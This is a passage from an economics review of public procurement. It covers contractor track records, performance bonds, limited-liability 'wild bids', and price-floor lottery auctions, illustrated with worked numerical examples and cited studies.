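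The estimate contributes nothing to this improvement. Bidding low gives a capable firm an 80% chance of the job and an incapable one a 20% chance, while bidding high gives neither any chance, so all firms bid low. Most winners are now capable, but only because firms are screened by track record. Overruns remain common, since 14 of the 38 contracts go to incapable firms.

A record is useful only if it can change the authority's decision. At I = 105, this record can do so when between 20% and 80% of firms are capable. Below that range, even a good rating is not reassuring enough, and above it the authority would hire a firm with a bad rating anyway. At I = 120 and γ = 0.6, a firm with a bad rating is still capable with probability 0.27. The authority needs a probability of only 0.2, so it ignores the record.

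Cantarelli and colleagues require q, the share of capable firms rated as able, to be above one half and r, the share of incapable firms rated as able, to be below it. They call any other record misleading. This requirement is stricter than necessary. A harsh record that rates 40% of capable firms and 10% of incapable ones as able gives fewer firms a good rating, but a good rating still raises the belief that a firm is capable to the same 0.63, because q is still four times r.

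A track record is less useful when the ratings are lenient. If 95% of capable firms and 90% of incapable ones get a good rating, that rating raises the belief that a firm is capable only from 0.30 to 0.31. The American system of contractor ratings seems to have this problem. In Brookings' *Idea to retire inflated performance ratings for contractors*, one of the system's designers says contracting officials commonly complain that ratings seldom vary enough to tell the bidders apart. The designer regrets letting contractors appeal a disappointing rating to someone above the contracting officer.

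Agency staff may also make the record less reliable. US agencies share their ratings, which makes a good rating more valuable to a firm, but Dini and Spagnolo point out that staff may have little reason to write truthful reports if they will not use the information themselves.

Firms can also try to hide their type, which Cantarelli and colleagues call signal jamming. In the example with 30 capable firms in 100, suppose incapable firms learn to disguise their past, which raises r, their chance of a good rating. Each becomes more likely to be hired until r passes 0.34. Above that, a good rating no longer raises the authority's belief that a firm is capable to 0.5, so the authority stops hiring anyone.

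### Losing the next contract

A bad record can also work as a penalty if it costs the firm future work. Suppose the authority never again hires a firm whose low bid led to an overrun. A firm that wins with a false low bid gains R today but loses R on every later contract it would have won honestly. So the firm stays honest if the number of later contracts it expects to win, discounted for delay, is at least one. The loss of these contracts replaces fC as the penalty, and the firm needs no cash to pay it.

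This threat is stronger when the authority builds more often and fewer firms share the work. At 5% interest, one contract every year forever is worth 20 contracts today. If 26 equally placed firms compete for one contract a year, each firm's expected future work is worth 0.77 contracts today, so lying is more profitable than honesty. Two contracts a year would raise that value to about 1.5, enough to make honesty more profitable.

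Twenty-six is realistic: *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2013) found that average in a sample of 12,136 Italian public works worth between 200,000 and 500,000 euros. Only 10% of the contracts went to a firm that had worked for the same authority before, so most contractors had little reason to expect more work from that authority. A record shared between authorities would give them more to lose.

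The threat also works only if the same firm can build some jobs at the low price but not others, because a firm that could never build at that price would have no honest wins to lose. This is less restrictive than it sounds. Ability here means whether a firm can build a particular road at a particular price, and its costs can change with the distance from its depot or the work it already has in hand.

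There is some evidence that firms respond to the prospect of future business. Coviello and colleagues describe a study by Gil and Marion of subcontracting on California's highways, in which firms that had worked together before bid lower, but only when they might work together again. In *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025) model a buyer who cannot prove poor quality in court but expects to buy again. The buyer can choose between an ordinary low-price auction and one that also gives points for past performance. They give conditions under which the value of future dealings can secure the quality the buyer wants.

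### A scoring system in Rome

The most detailed field evidence comes from Acea, which supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. After several fatal accidents, it began in 2007 to score the contractors who maintained its power grid. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, who had helped design the scoring system, followed its results over ten years in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016).

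Acea's engineers drew up a list of 136 items to check on site, 51 on safety and 85 on quality. They chose sites and inspection teams at random. Inspectors marked each item they could check as compliant or not, and a firm's reputation index, between 0 and 1, was a weighted average of its results over the past 12 months. In December 2007, after two months of inspections, Acea told its contractors that it would use the scores in future auctions, where price would count for 75% and the index for 25%. With those weights, a firm with an index of 0.9 could beat a rival with 0.5 even if the rival's discount was 13 percentage points deeper.

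Compliance was about 25% before the announcement. It passed 80% before Acea held its first auction under the new rule, in May 2010, and later settled at around 90%. Contractors improved most on the most heavily weighted items, which suggests that they were working to raise their scores. They do not seem to have neglected what Acea did not score, since overruns and delays did not get worse, and customers' long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year relative to those of other Italian distributors.

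Acea paid little or nothing for this. Relative to discounts in other buyers' auctions for the same kind of work, its winning discounts first rose by about 6% of the reserve price (the maximum it would pay), as firms competed for contracts on which they could earn a score. They fell back by a similar amount once most firms had good scores. In a later analysis of the same auctions, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023), Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that the scoring rule raised the winners' costs but reduced their information rents, the profit a firm makes because the buyer cannot see its costs. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so contractors paid for much of the improvement through lower profits.

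Decarolis and colleagues found little sign that the scores drove out bad firms. Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid after it, but they had left gradually, and their winning bids had looked much like those of the firms that stayed. All groups of contractors improved. This matters for signalling because the 2013 benchmark model treats a firm's type as fixed, so a record can only help the authority choose between firms. Acea's record mostly worked as a threat that changed how firms behaved, which fits the account of lost contracts better.

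Acea dropped the scoring auctions after about a year because of doubts about whether European law allowed them, and went back to awarding contracts on price alone. Compliance stayed high, but Acea had also given its inspectors the power to stop work and payments after serious violations, so a direct penalty had replaced the reputational one.

None of this directly measures whether low bids became more truthful, because Acea scored safety and workmanship, not the accuracy of prices. The closest evidence is that discounts of a third or more disappeared after the announcement, even among firms that had bid before it. Buyers associate discounts that large with poor work, according to Decarolis and colleagues. But when the scoring auctions began, the average winning discount rose to 29%, in a market where discounts were rising generally. The scores may have discouraged reckless bids for a while,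 but very low bids later returned.

### Firms without a record

A newcomer has no rating, so the authority's belief about it stays at γ. In the example with γ = 0.3, that is too low for the authority to hire it, and a firm that nobody hires cannot earn a rating. Spagnolo (2012), in *Reputation, competition, and entry in procurement*, notes that Europe restricts the use of past performance in choosing contractors while the United States encourages it. Much of the disagreement comes from the fear that using past performance shuts out new firms. Acea addressed this problem by giving newcomers the average score of the other bidders.

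Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past performance and entry in procurement*, tested several answers in a laboratory in Rome with 243 participants. Two established firms competed in three auctions in a row, and the lowest bid won. The winner of each auction then chose to deliver either high quality, which cost 2.00 euros, or low quality, which cost 1.50 euros. A third firm, which could produce low quality for 0.125 euros, could enter the last auction or take 1 euro for staying out.

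In the version without scoring, quality had no effect on later auctions. In the other three versions, a firm that delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. These versions differed in the score they gave a newcomer. A winning newcomer received only its bid with a score of zero, one and a half times its bid with a medium score, and double its bid with the top score.

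| Newcomer's score | High quality in first auction | Newcomers entering | Buyer's average payment (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 18% | 61% | 1.90 |
| Zero | 82% | 42% | 2.08 |
| Medium | 77% | 69% | 1.98 |
| Top | 78% | 67% | 2.14 |

Scoring raised quality about fourfold in the first auction, whatever score newcomers started with. Entry fell when they started at zero, but the results varied so much across sessions that the drop could be due to chance. Entry rose by a statistically significant amount when they started with a medium or top score. The medium score cost the buyer about 4% more than no scoring, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a track-record system need not keep new firms out, at least if it gives firms without a record a medium score.

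In the scored versions, high quality fell to between 9% and 17% in the last auction, when bidders no longer had future work to lose. A contractor on its last job for an authority is in the same position.

Track records also give firms a reason to bid low. With the medium score, the average winning bid in the first auction was 1.67 euros, and 77% of winners then delivered quality that cost them 2.00 euros. Many of them must have taken a loss to earn the advantage in the next auction, much as Acea's contractors offered deeper discounts while they were building up their scores. A firm investing in its reputation may deliver the work in full at the price it bid and absorb the loss, even though it counts as incapable under the definition used so far because that price does not cover its costs.

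## The view that low bids come from firms with little to lose

A penalty deters only a contractor that can pay it. Under the condition fC ≥ R, incapable firms stayed honest because an overrun would cost them 10 million euros. But a firm with only 2 million in assets would go bankrupt after losing that much, and limited liability would protect its owners from the rest of the bill. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) builds a theory of low bids on this protection. The "gambling" in the title refers to a firm near failure taking a risky job at a low price. A good outcome may save the firm, and a bad one leaves it little worse off than it would have been anyway.

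### Why the poorest firm bids lowest

In their model every firm faces the same uncertain cost, which nobody learns until work has begun. The expected cost is c. With probability p the work goes badly and costs b more than c. Otherwise it goes well and costs g less, and the two cancel out on average. (The letters b and p have new meanings here.) Firms differ only in their assets A, which the authority cannot see. So no firm knows when it bids whether it can build for a low price, because that depends on luck that all the firms share.

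In the model by Calveras and colleagues, the lowest bidder wins the contract and is paid the second-lowest bid. A firm's bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid, so its best bid is the lowest price at which it would take the job. Most real tenders pay the winner its own bid, but Calveras and colleagues prove that both rules give the same expected outcome in their setting.

A firm with assets of at least b can survive the bad outcome at a price of c, so it counts both outcomes in full and bids c. A firm with less than b goes bankrupt in the bad outcome and ends up with nothing, however large the loss. In the good outcome it keeps its assets and earns P − (c − g), where P is the price. It is indifferent about taking the job when

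(1 − p)(A + P − c + g) = A,

which gives a bid of

P = c − g + A·p/(1 − p).

Let c be 100, b and g both 20, and p one half, with money in millions of euros. A firm with no assets then bids 80, a firm with 10 bids 90, and a firm with 20 or more bids 100. The firm with no assets breaks even at 80 if the work goes well, and somebody else covers the loss if it goes badly.

Suppose these three firms compete. The penniless one wins with a bid of 80 and receives a price of 90. Half the time, the road costs 80 to build and the firm earns 10. The other half, the road costs 120, the firm goes bankrupt, and the authority has to finish the job and cover the costs of the delay, the lawyers and a second tender. If those additional costs come to 10, the authority pays 110 on average, when it could have hired the solvent firm for 100.

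In the 2013 road-tender game, the authority learned nothing from a low bid when every firm sent one. Here it can calculate a firm's assets by subtracting 80 from the bid, and a lower bid is worse news. But the bids reveal assets only because the lowest one wins. If the authority announced that it would reject anything below 100, the poor firms would bid 100 too.

More bidders make it more likely that the winner is at risk of bankruptcy. The winner is at risk whenever at least one firm with assets below 20 enters. If 20% of firms have assets that low, the probability of this with n bidders is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 36% for two bidders, 89% for ten, and 99.7% for 26, the average number in Coviello and colleagues' Italian sample. Since the work goes badly half the time, about half of these winners would fail.

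Calveras and colleagues decline to conclude that authorities should discourage bidders, because their model leaves out the usual benefit of a larger field, the chance that it includes a firm with lower costs. When costs differ, a bid is also harder to interpret, since a solvent firm with an expected cost of 85 and a firm with ordinary costs and 5 million in assets both bid 85.

### Why a cleverer award rule does not help

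Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2009) proved in *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* that poorer firms win at least as often as richer ones under every incentive-compatible rule in a broad class. Each such rule amounts to a menu of prices and chances of winning, in which every firm does best by choosing the option meant for it. An authority therefore cannot favour sound firms by switching to another rule in this class.

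Suppose the authority offers the firm with 20 million an 80% chance of winning at a price of 105, and the penniless firm a 40% chance. The richer firm makes 5 on average if it wins, so the 80% chance is worth 4 to it. The penniless firm would make 25 at that price if the work went well and lose nothing if it went badly, so the 80% chance is worth 10 to it. To stop the penniless firm from claiming to be rich, the authority has to make the 40% chance worth 10 as well, which takes a price of 125. But at 125 neither firm can go bankrupt, and the richer firm would also make 25 on average. The 40% chance is then worth 10 to the richer firm too, so it would choose that over the 80% chance, which is worth only 4.

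A poor firm minds a price cut less than a rich firm does, because it cares about the price only in the outcomes where it stays in business. So whenever a rich firm would accept a lower price for a better chance of winning, a poor firm would too.

The authority's safest remaining choice is to fix a price and draw lots, which treats all firms alike. At a fixed price of 100, the winner has a 20% chance of being a firm at risk, whether two or ten firms enter.

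Drawing lots sounds expensive, but Burguet and colleagues show that some of it can save money even when bankruptcy itself costs the authority nothing. In one of their examples, scaled up to an expected cost of 100 million, the cost can fall anywhere between 0 and 200 million. Each of two bidders has no assets (probability 10%), 60 million (10%) or 100 million (80%). If the authority always picks the poorer firm, it pays on average 4.3 million more than the road costs. If it treats the two richer types alike and draws lots between them, it pays only 2.6 million more. The saving comes from the penniless firm. By posing as a firm with 60 million it would now win 45% of the time instead of 85%, so it accepts a much lower price for the near-certain win that it gets by admitting to being poor. (Price floors, which lump together the poorest firms instead, never save money in this setting.)

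The theorem requires that all firms have the same costs and that losing bidders pay nothing. The first assumption limits its practical use more, since price competition exists largely to find the cheaper builder. Burguet and colleagues acknowledge that their results need careful handling where firms' costs differ a lot.

Chillemi and Mezzetti, in *Procurement Under Default Risk* (2009), drop the second assumption. If an unfinished project would be very costly, the best rule they find is a lottery with an entry fee. In the running example, the authority would pay the winner 120, enough to cover even the bad outcome. Winning is then worth 20 on average, so each of ten entrants expects to gain 2, and the authority can charge each of them 2 to enter. It collects 20, pays out 120, and gets a finished road for 100 net, which is the expected cost.

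A penniless firm cannot pay the fee of 2 million euros. Burguet and colleagues excluded payments from losing bidders for roughly this reason. Chillemi and Mezzetti answer that the fee falls as the number of bidders rises, so more bidders help in their scheme. With a hundred bidders, the fee would be 200,000 euros. When an unfinished project costs the authority little, even their best rule gives the contract to the firm with the least to lose.

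Access to credit can also reverse the ranking. In Zheng's *High Bids and Broke Winners* (2001), bidders in an ordinary sale can borrow to pay for what they win. As Chillemi and Mezzetti summarise it, the poorest bidder wins when interest rates are low and the richest wins when rates are high. In 1996, the US government auctioned radio frequencies for about 10 billion dollars and let the winners pay later at below-market interest rates. Many winners, including NextWave, went bankrupt.

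### When tougher liability picks a worse firm

According to Chillemi and Mezzetti, Spulber was the first to point out, in *Auctions and Contract Enforcement* (1990), that auctions can give contractors a reason to default. His remedy, making a defaulting contractor pay for the loss it causes, restores efficiency in his model. Ganuza and Gomez (2014) show in *Procurement and Accidents* that, under limited liability, a heavier penalty can reduce efficiency, which they call the liability curse.

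In this argument, a contractor can take precautions that make the project less likely to injure third parties. If an accident happens, the contractor must pay for the harm unless its precautions met a legal standard. A well-funded firm meets the standard and adds the cost to its bid, while a firm with no assets skips most of the precautions, since a court cannot collect from it, and bids little more than its building cost.

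In one of their examples, converted to millions of euros, a solvent firm can build for 50 and a penniless one for 61. An accident would cause 90 in harm. If the standard requires precautions costing 10, the solvent firm bids 60 and wins. If the standard rises to 12, the solvent firm bids 62 and the penniless firm still bids 61. The stricter standard makes the project more dangerous, because the contract now goes to a poorer firm that is worse at building and spends under 3,000 euros on precautions.

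This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use penalties to make low estimates honest, because raising the contractor's share of an overrun likewise raises only the bids of firms that would pay it. The result does not always hold, though. Ganuza and Gomez show that the most efficient firm always wins if the standard is low enough. If that firm is also the poorest, it wins under any standard. They recommend checking assets before the tender or making someone else liable for the contractor's debts.

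### How a performance bond works

A performance bond is a guarantee from a third company, the surety, that the contractor will complete the job. The authority announces the size of the bond it requires. Each bidder applies to a surety, which examines the bidder's accounts, past jobs and staff and quotes a fee. The winner pays the fee and gives the bond to the authority. If the winner later runs out of money, the surety either pays for the work to be finished or pays the authority the amount of the bond, whichever is cheaper.

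Calveras and colleagues assume that sureties can see a firm's assets and compete until they make no profit. If we keep the same numbers as before and ignore interest for now, a bond of 40 million changes the bids as follows.

| Firm's assets | Bid without bond | Bid with bond | Surety's fee | Surety pays if work goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
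| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the penniless firm wins at 100, it pays the surety 20 and has 80 left to build with, which is just enough if the work goes well. If the work goes badly, the road costs 120 and the surety has to cover the missing 40. This happens half the time, so the surety breaks even on a fee of 20. The bond has to be 40 even though the bad shock is only 20, because the fee leaves the firm with 20 less to spend on the road. In general, for a shock of size b that occurs with probability p, the bond has to be at least b/(1 − p). With any smaller bond, the surety would rather pay it out than finish the road.

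A bond of 20, for example, would only raise the penniless firm's bid to 90. The firm would still beat its solvent rivals and still leave the road unfinished half the time.

With the full bond, the authority pays 100 and always gets its road. It also learns nothing from the bids, since they are all the same. The surety now bears the risk, and its fee reflects each firm's finances.

*Surety Bonds with Fair and Unfair Pricing* (Wambach and Engel, 2010) shows that the order of the bids can reverse. If sureties charge 10% more than the expected payout, the penniless firm's fee rises to 22 and it has to bid 102, while the solvent firm still bids 100. A low bid then indicates sound finances. The paper puts actual US fees at between 0.5% and 3% of the project's value, far below the 20% in the example. Either real contracts are far less risky than the example, or sureties turn the weakest firms away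 instead of charging them for the risk.

A letter of credit is similar to a bond, but the contractor must pledge its own assets to a bank, which passes them to the authority if the contractor fails. The bank takes no risk, so it has no reason to examine the firm. Suppose the authority asks for a letter of 10 million. The penniless firm cannot provide one and drops out. But the firm with 20 million now has only 10 million to draw on during construction, and a bad outcome that it could otherwise have survived will bankrupt it. Calveras and colleagues conclude that letters of credit make the remaining bidders more fragile.

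### How large the bond should be

The United States has required bonds on federal construction since the Heard Act of 1894, which the Miller Act replaced in 1935. In the late nineteenth century anyone could set up as a builder, and many who did failed. Calveras and colleagues write that most of the firms that went bankrupt during a public project had been close to bankruptcy before they won it. That fits the theory, but weak firms would fail more often than strong ones even if they won no more than a proportionate share of contracts.

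FAR's *28.102-1 General* (2026), part of the US government's purchasing rules, requires a performance bond for contracts above 150,000 dollars. The bond usually covers 100% of the contract price, which Calveras and colleagues think can be too much. They assume that a surety has to set aside the full amount of the bond and charges fees to recover the interest it loses. At 5% interest, a bond of 40 million adds 2 million to every bid in the example. A bond equal to the whole price adds 5.3 million, and the extra 3.3 million brings no benefit because the smaller bond already ensured that the road would be finished.

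Their deeper objection is that the 100% rule ties the bond to a project's cost, although the danger comes from uncertainty about that cost. Under the rule, a familiar local road and an undersea tunnel would need the same bond if they had the same price. In their simulations, the best bond grows with the size of the possible shock, the number of bidders and the cost of a bankruptcy, and shrinks when firms are better funded.

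Wambach and Engel reply that a surety can keep the money invested while the bond is outstanding, so a larger bond need not cost more. If fees depend only on the risk, a bond that is too large does no harm. The 100% rule might be too lax. For example, if the work had an expected cost of 100 and was equally likely to cost 60 more or 60 less, the bond would have to be 120.

The disagreement is about how sureties set their prices, and the evidence is mixed. In ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, the head of a surety brokers' association says that a smaller bond does not make the surety relax its checks, since its losses can exceed the face amount. That favours Wambach and Engel. But the same article reports that full-value bonds on very large projects had become so expensive that they priced out bidders, and that some states had cut the requirement to a third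 or a quarter of the cost. Size does seem to matter at that scale. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also lets federal officials set a lower percentage.

In 2014 Indiana signed a 325-million-dollar contract with the Spanish group Isolux Corsán for an extension of the I-69 highway. The group's bid was 30% below the next one, and the state required a performance bond for only 25% of the cost. After four delays the state ended the contract in 2017. It recovered 50 million dollars from the developer but, according to ENR, still had to find 115 million for higher construction costs and 12 million for bondholders. The combination of a very low bid, a partial bond and an unfinished road fits the model. However, one case cannot show that weak finances caused the low bid, and other authorities have cut their bonds without trouble.

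### Whether bonding works

The best evidence comes from Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), who studied US federal contracts from 2005 to 2015 in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*. They compared similar construction jobs with and without a bond, using variation in the contract value above which a bond is required. This threshold rose from 100,000 to 150,000 dollars in 2010 (Federal Register, 2023). Bonding reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. They estimate that it saved about 4% of the federal construction budget after fees.

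These gains could arise because sureties keep weak firms out, as in the model, or because they watch the contractor once work begins. Giuffrida and Rovigatti find suggestive evidence of both. A comparison around a threshold of this size is also less informative about a road costing 100 million than about a school roof.

The surety industry makes much larger claims. SFAA (2023), a surety trade association's fact sheet, says that projects without bonds are perhaps ten times as likely to default, and that finishing them after a default costs 85% more. An Ernst & Young study cited in NASBP (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but it was prepared for the same association. Even if the figures are right, they do not measure a bond's effect on a given contractor. Firms that no surety will back have to look for work that needs no bond, so part of the gap comes from differences between the firms that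 do bonded and unbonded work.

The gains from bonding have to be weighed against the fees on the great majority of contracts, which never fail. FHWA calculated that five states could have saved between $1.2 million and $7.9 million over five years by requiring bonds only on projects above $1 million, and between $6.5 million and $26 million by raising the threshold to $10 million. It judged the added risk of default to be small. Federal policy is moving in the other direction. The inflation adjustments in the Federal Register (2025) exclude the bond threshold, so as prices rise, the rule covers jobs that are smaller in real terms.

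Bonds can also exclude firms that would have done the work well. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), an article in the *American University Law Review*, presents evidence that the bond requirement keeps women- and minority-owned businesses out of federal construction, and argues for reconsidering it on smaller projects. It also objects that sureties duplicate a check that contracting officers must already make. The models leave out this exclusion of capable firms because they assume that sureties know every firm's assets exactly and will back any firm for the right fee. If a real surety misjudges a small, efficient builder and refuses the bond, the authority never receives what might have been a low bid from a capable firm.

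## The view that low bids come with low quality

A contractor can bid low, stay solvent, finish within the price and still deliver a bad road. "Maybe in two years the road will start cracking," the economist Nicola Persico says in Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (2024). By then the authority has paid for it. This contractor counts as capable under the definition used so far, because it can build for the price it bids. Its costs are low because it uses shoddy materials or less skilled crews, in ways that the contract cannot specify and nobody can check at handover. A performance bond offers little protection because the contractor does finish the job.

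### When a random choice beats an auction

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, worked out how an authority should buy when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient, and that it is often better to make the firms take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time, in a set order, until one accepts. They explain in an earlier draft that the lowest bidder typically supplies the lowest quality.

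A small example (not theirs) shows when this matters. Two firms have costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, in units of, say, 100 million euros. Each extra unit a firm spends on building makes the road worth k units more to the authority. In a second-price auction, where the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, each firm bids its cost. On average, the winner's cost is 1/3 and the price is 2/3.

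The authority could instead pick a firm at random and offer it a price of 1, which any firm would accept. The builder's average cost is then 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the road is worth k/6 more, while the price is 1/3 higher. The random choice is better for the authority if k is above 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the random choice still creates more value in total, but the contractors' profits rise by more than the total gain, so the authority is worse off.

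An authority that knows high-cost firms build better would like to hire the firm with the highest cost, but it faces the same obstacle as an authority that wants to favour richer firms. If claiming a high cost improved a firm's chances, low-cost firms would claim one too. The most the authority can do for the better builders is give both kinds of firm the same chance.

### A floor and a draw

Manelli and Vincent (2003), in *Duality in Procurement Design*, found settings in which combinations of auctions and fixed offers are optimal. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, proposed a version that needs only one round of sealed bids, which they call the lowball lottery auction (LoLA).

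The authority announces a floor price and, optionally, a maximum price, then runs a second-price auction that accepts only bids within that range. If several firms bid the floor, the authority draws lots among them and pays the winner the floor. Whatever its rivals do, a firm does best to bid its cost if that is above the floor, and to bid the floor otherwise. A low-cost firm can therefore still win, but it cannot underbid other firms that bid the floor.

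In Lopomo and colleagues' example, two firms again have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A road built by a firm with cost c is worth 4c − 2c² to the authority, so extra spending adds the most value when the firm's cost is very low. A firm with a cost of 0.2 builds a road worth 0.72, and one with a cost of 0.6 builds one worth 1.68.

In a plain second-price auction between these two firms, the cheaper firm wins and the authority pays 0.6 for a road worth 0.72, leaving a surplus of 0.12. With a floor of 0.75, both firms bid 0.75 and each wins half the time. The road is then worth 1.20 on average, and the surplus rises to 0.45. But if the firms' costs are 0.2 and 0.9, then with or without the floor, the cheaper firm wins and the authority pays 0.9 for a road worth 0.72.

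Averaged over all possible costs, the authority's surplus with a floor of p is

1/3 + (1/3)p³(1 − p).

The letter p now stands for the floor. This is a plain auction when p is 0 and a pure lottery when p is 1, and both give 0.33. The best floor is 3/4, which gives about 0.37. Both firms have costs below that floor with probability 9/16. When they do, the authority pays 0.25 more on average than in a plain auction, but gets a road worth about 0.31 more.

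The buyer in a LoLA can also pay the winner its own bid, as in most real tenders, but the minimum bid then has to be higher and depends on the number of bidders. By Lopomo and colleagues' formula, the minimum would be 0.80 for the two firms in the example and almost exactly 0.75 for ten.

### Why the floor pools the cheapest firms

The best floor is 0.75 because of how the floor affects which firms enter the draw. A firm whose cost is just above the floor loses to every firm below the floor, but it joins the draw if the authority raises the floor slightly. Raising the floor helps the authority if this firm is a better choice than the average firm already in the draw.

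The comparison has to include information rents, because a higher price for an expensive firm raises the profit of every cheaper firm that could have claimed the same cost. With evenly spread costs, the rent adds another c to the firm's cost of c, so hiring the firm is worth 4c − 2c² − 2c, or 2c(1 − c). This value is highest at a cost of 0.5, but the floor should be higher than that, because a firm with a cost of 0.6 is worth 0.48, while firms with lower costs are worth 0.36 on average. At a cost of 0.75, both values are 0.375.

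The best floor is the same however many firms bid, but the damage from a plain auction depends on the number of bidders. The next table extends the example to more bidders and gives the authority's average surplus.

| Number of bidders | Lowest bid wins | Floor of 0.75 | Pure lottery at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

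With ten bidders, the cheapest firm is usually very cheap and builds very poor roads. Competition therefore lowers the value of the road by more than it lowers the price. The floor prevents this because the winner is then chosen at random from all the firms below 0.75.

In the plain auction, every bid reveals the firm's cost and therefore the quality of the road it would build. A low bid here indicates a low-quality road. As in the bankruptcy model, though, the authority cannot act on this information without changing how firms bid. If it sets a floor on bids, it gives up some of the information to get a better builder on average.

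### If cheap firms build just as well

A firm may have low costs because its depot is nearby or its managers are good. If quality is unrelated to cost, a plain auction is best, and a floor of 0.75 only raises the price. In the two-firm example, the floor would then cost the authority 0.14 per tender, four times the 0.035 it gains from the floor when quality rises with cost as assumed. An authority should therefore be at least 80% sure that quality rises with cost in this way before it prefers this floor to none.

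An unsure authority could set a lower floor. At 80% confidence the best floor is about 0.56, and at 50% or less it is best to have none. The theory allows some low-cost firms to be good, since v(c), the value of a road from a firm with cost c, can be an average over good and bad firms with the same cost, but this average has to rise steeply with c.

Lopomo and colleagues calculated how much Italian authorities might have gained from a LoLA, using data from Francesco Decarolis on contracts awarded to the lowest bidder. The data include the winners' delays and cost overruns, and an estimate of how firms' costs vary. There is no data on how the losing bidders would have performed, so the researchers had to assume how closely performance follows cost. A parameter sets the strength of this link, from 0 (no link) to 1 (lower-cost firms always have worse delays and overruns).

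With seven bidders per contract, the best LoLA raises the authority's surplus by 15% if the parameter is 1 and by about 2.5% if it is around one half. If the parameter is 0, the best LoLA has no floor, so there is no gain. Kellogg Insight reports the savings as "a few percentage points", which makes them sound too much like a finding, because their size depends on the parameter.

Lopomo and colleagues also assumed that each percentage point of delay or overrun costs the authority 2,000 euros, a figure they chose because it gave plausible results. They had to assume a value for a job with no delay or overrun, too. A higher value would leave the gain in euros unchanged but make it a smaller percentage. Delays and overruns also don't measure durability, such as whether a road cracks after two years. Lopomo and colleagues say that they are demonstrating a method, not making policy recommendations,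 and the result is best read that way.

### Gaps in other places

A floor is the right tool only if the net worth of hiring a firm rises with its cost up to some point and then falls, as 2c(1 − c) does. Zhang (2026) drops this condition in *Optimal Procurement Design*. The best rule is then a "bid-restricted auction", in which firms may bid only within certain intervals. A firm whose cost falls in a gap bids the next permitted price above it, so all the firms in that gap tie and the authority draws lots among them. A LoLA is the special case with a single interval and a gap below it.

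In one of Zhang's examples, the authority buys a component that is useful until it breaks down. More expensive components last longer, and near the top of the range a little extra spending adds a lot of life. There are two firms, with costs again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a component from a firm with cost c is worth 1/(1.33 − c). The best rule allows any bid up to 0.346, or a bid of exactly 1. It gives the authority 0.448, compared with 0.413 from a plain auction and 0.394 from a pure lottery. A floor would not help, because price competition does little harm among low-cost firms and more among high-cost ones.

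Under the usual second-price rule, the gap gives firms a reason to undercut each other. If two firms with costs of 0.5 both bid 1, each wins half the time and expects to gain 0.25. If one of them bid 0.346 instead, it would win for certain, receive 1 and gain 0.5. Zhang's rule therefore cuts the payment in this case to 0.673. The firm would then gain only 0.173 by undercutting, which is less than 0.25, so it stays at 1.

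To use these auctions, an authority must know how value changes with cost across the whole range. The appropriate design has a floor in Lopomo and colleagues' example and a gap higher up in Zhang's, and an authority that confused the two would suppress competition where it was useful.

### Lotteries in practice

*Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) also reviews simpler designs. The simplest sets a maximum price and draws lots among all the qualified firms that accept it. Another, the third-price lottery, draws lots between the two lowest bidders and pays the winner the third-lowest bid. In Lopomo and colleagues' example with three bidders, the third-price lottery would give the authority 0.35, better than a plain auction or a pure lottery and nearly as good as the best floor. With ten bidders it would give only 0.21, because the two lowest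 bidders are then both likely to be bad. Its advantage is that the authority doesn't have to calculate a floor.

Few governments have tried explicit lotteries. Uruguay uses them for small public works, and Ecuador has done so since 2009. In Ecuador, winning firms grew for a while but not in the long run. Political connections did not improve a firm's chances in the draw, though they did help firms win discretionary contracts. Lotteries went worse in Bangladesh, where larger firms set up several companies to get more tickets and some inexperienced winners ran into serious trouble with the work. None of these results shows whether lotteries lead to better roads than auctions do.

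The Bangladeshi trick would also work against a LoLA. Any firm willing to bid the floor could enter under three names and triple its lottery tickets, but the theory assumes a fixed number of separate bidders.

Subcontracting is another weak point of the lottery. Estache and colleagues see it as a benefit, because an expensive firm that wins the draw can pass the work to the cheapest builder and no efficiency is lost. That is true if the cheapest builder is efficient, but if it is cheap because it builds badly, the authority pays the floor price and still gets the badly built road it was trying to avoid.

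Some reasons for price floors and lotteries are unrelated to workmanship. Estache and colleagues suggest that an official who might take bribes could name two firms and let a draw decide between them, which makes a bribe less valuable. Their paper and that of Lopomo and colleagues both cite work by Chassang and Ortner on price floors and bidding cartels. A cartel keeps prices up by threatening to undercut any member that breaks the agreement, and a floor limits how far it can undercut them. Introducing a floor can therefore lower the winning bids.

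### The dispute over price floors

Burguet and colleagues model firms that differ only in their assets and conclude that a price floor is never optimal. The road that costs 80 or 120 million with equal probability illustrates their argument. Suppose the award rule gives a firm with 10 million in assets a 40% chance of winning at a price of 100 million, which is worth 2 million to it on average. A floor that pools it with a penniless firm raises its chance to, say, 50%. The firm could still get 2 million on average by posing as a richer one, so the authority has to leave it that much, but a price of 98 million is now enough to do so.

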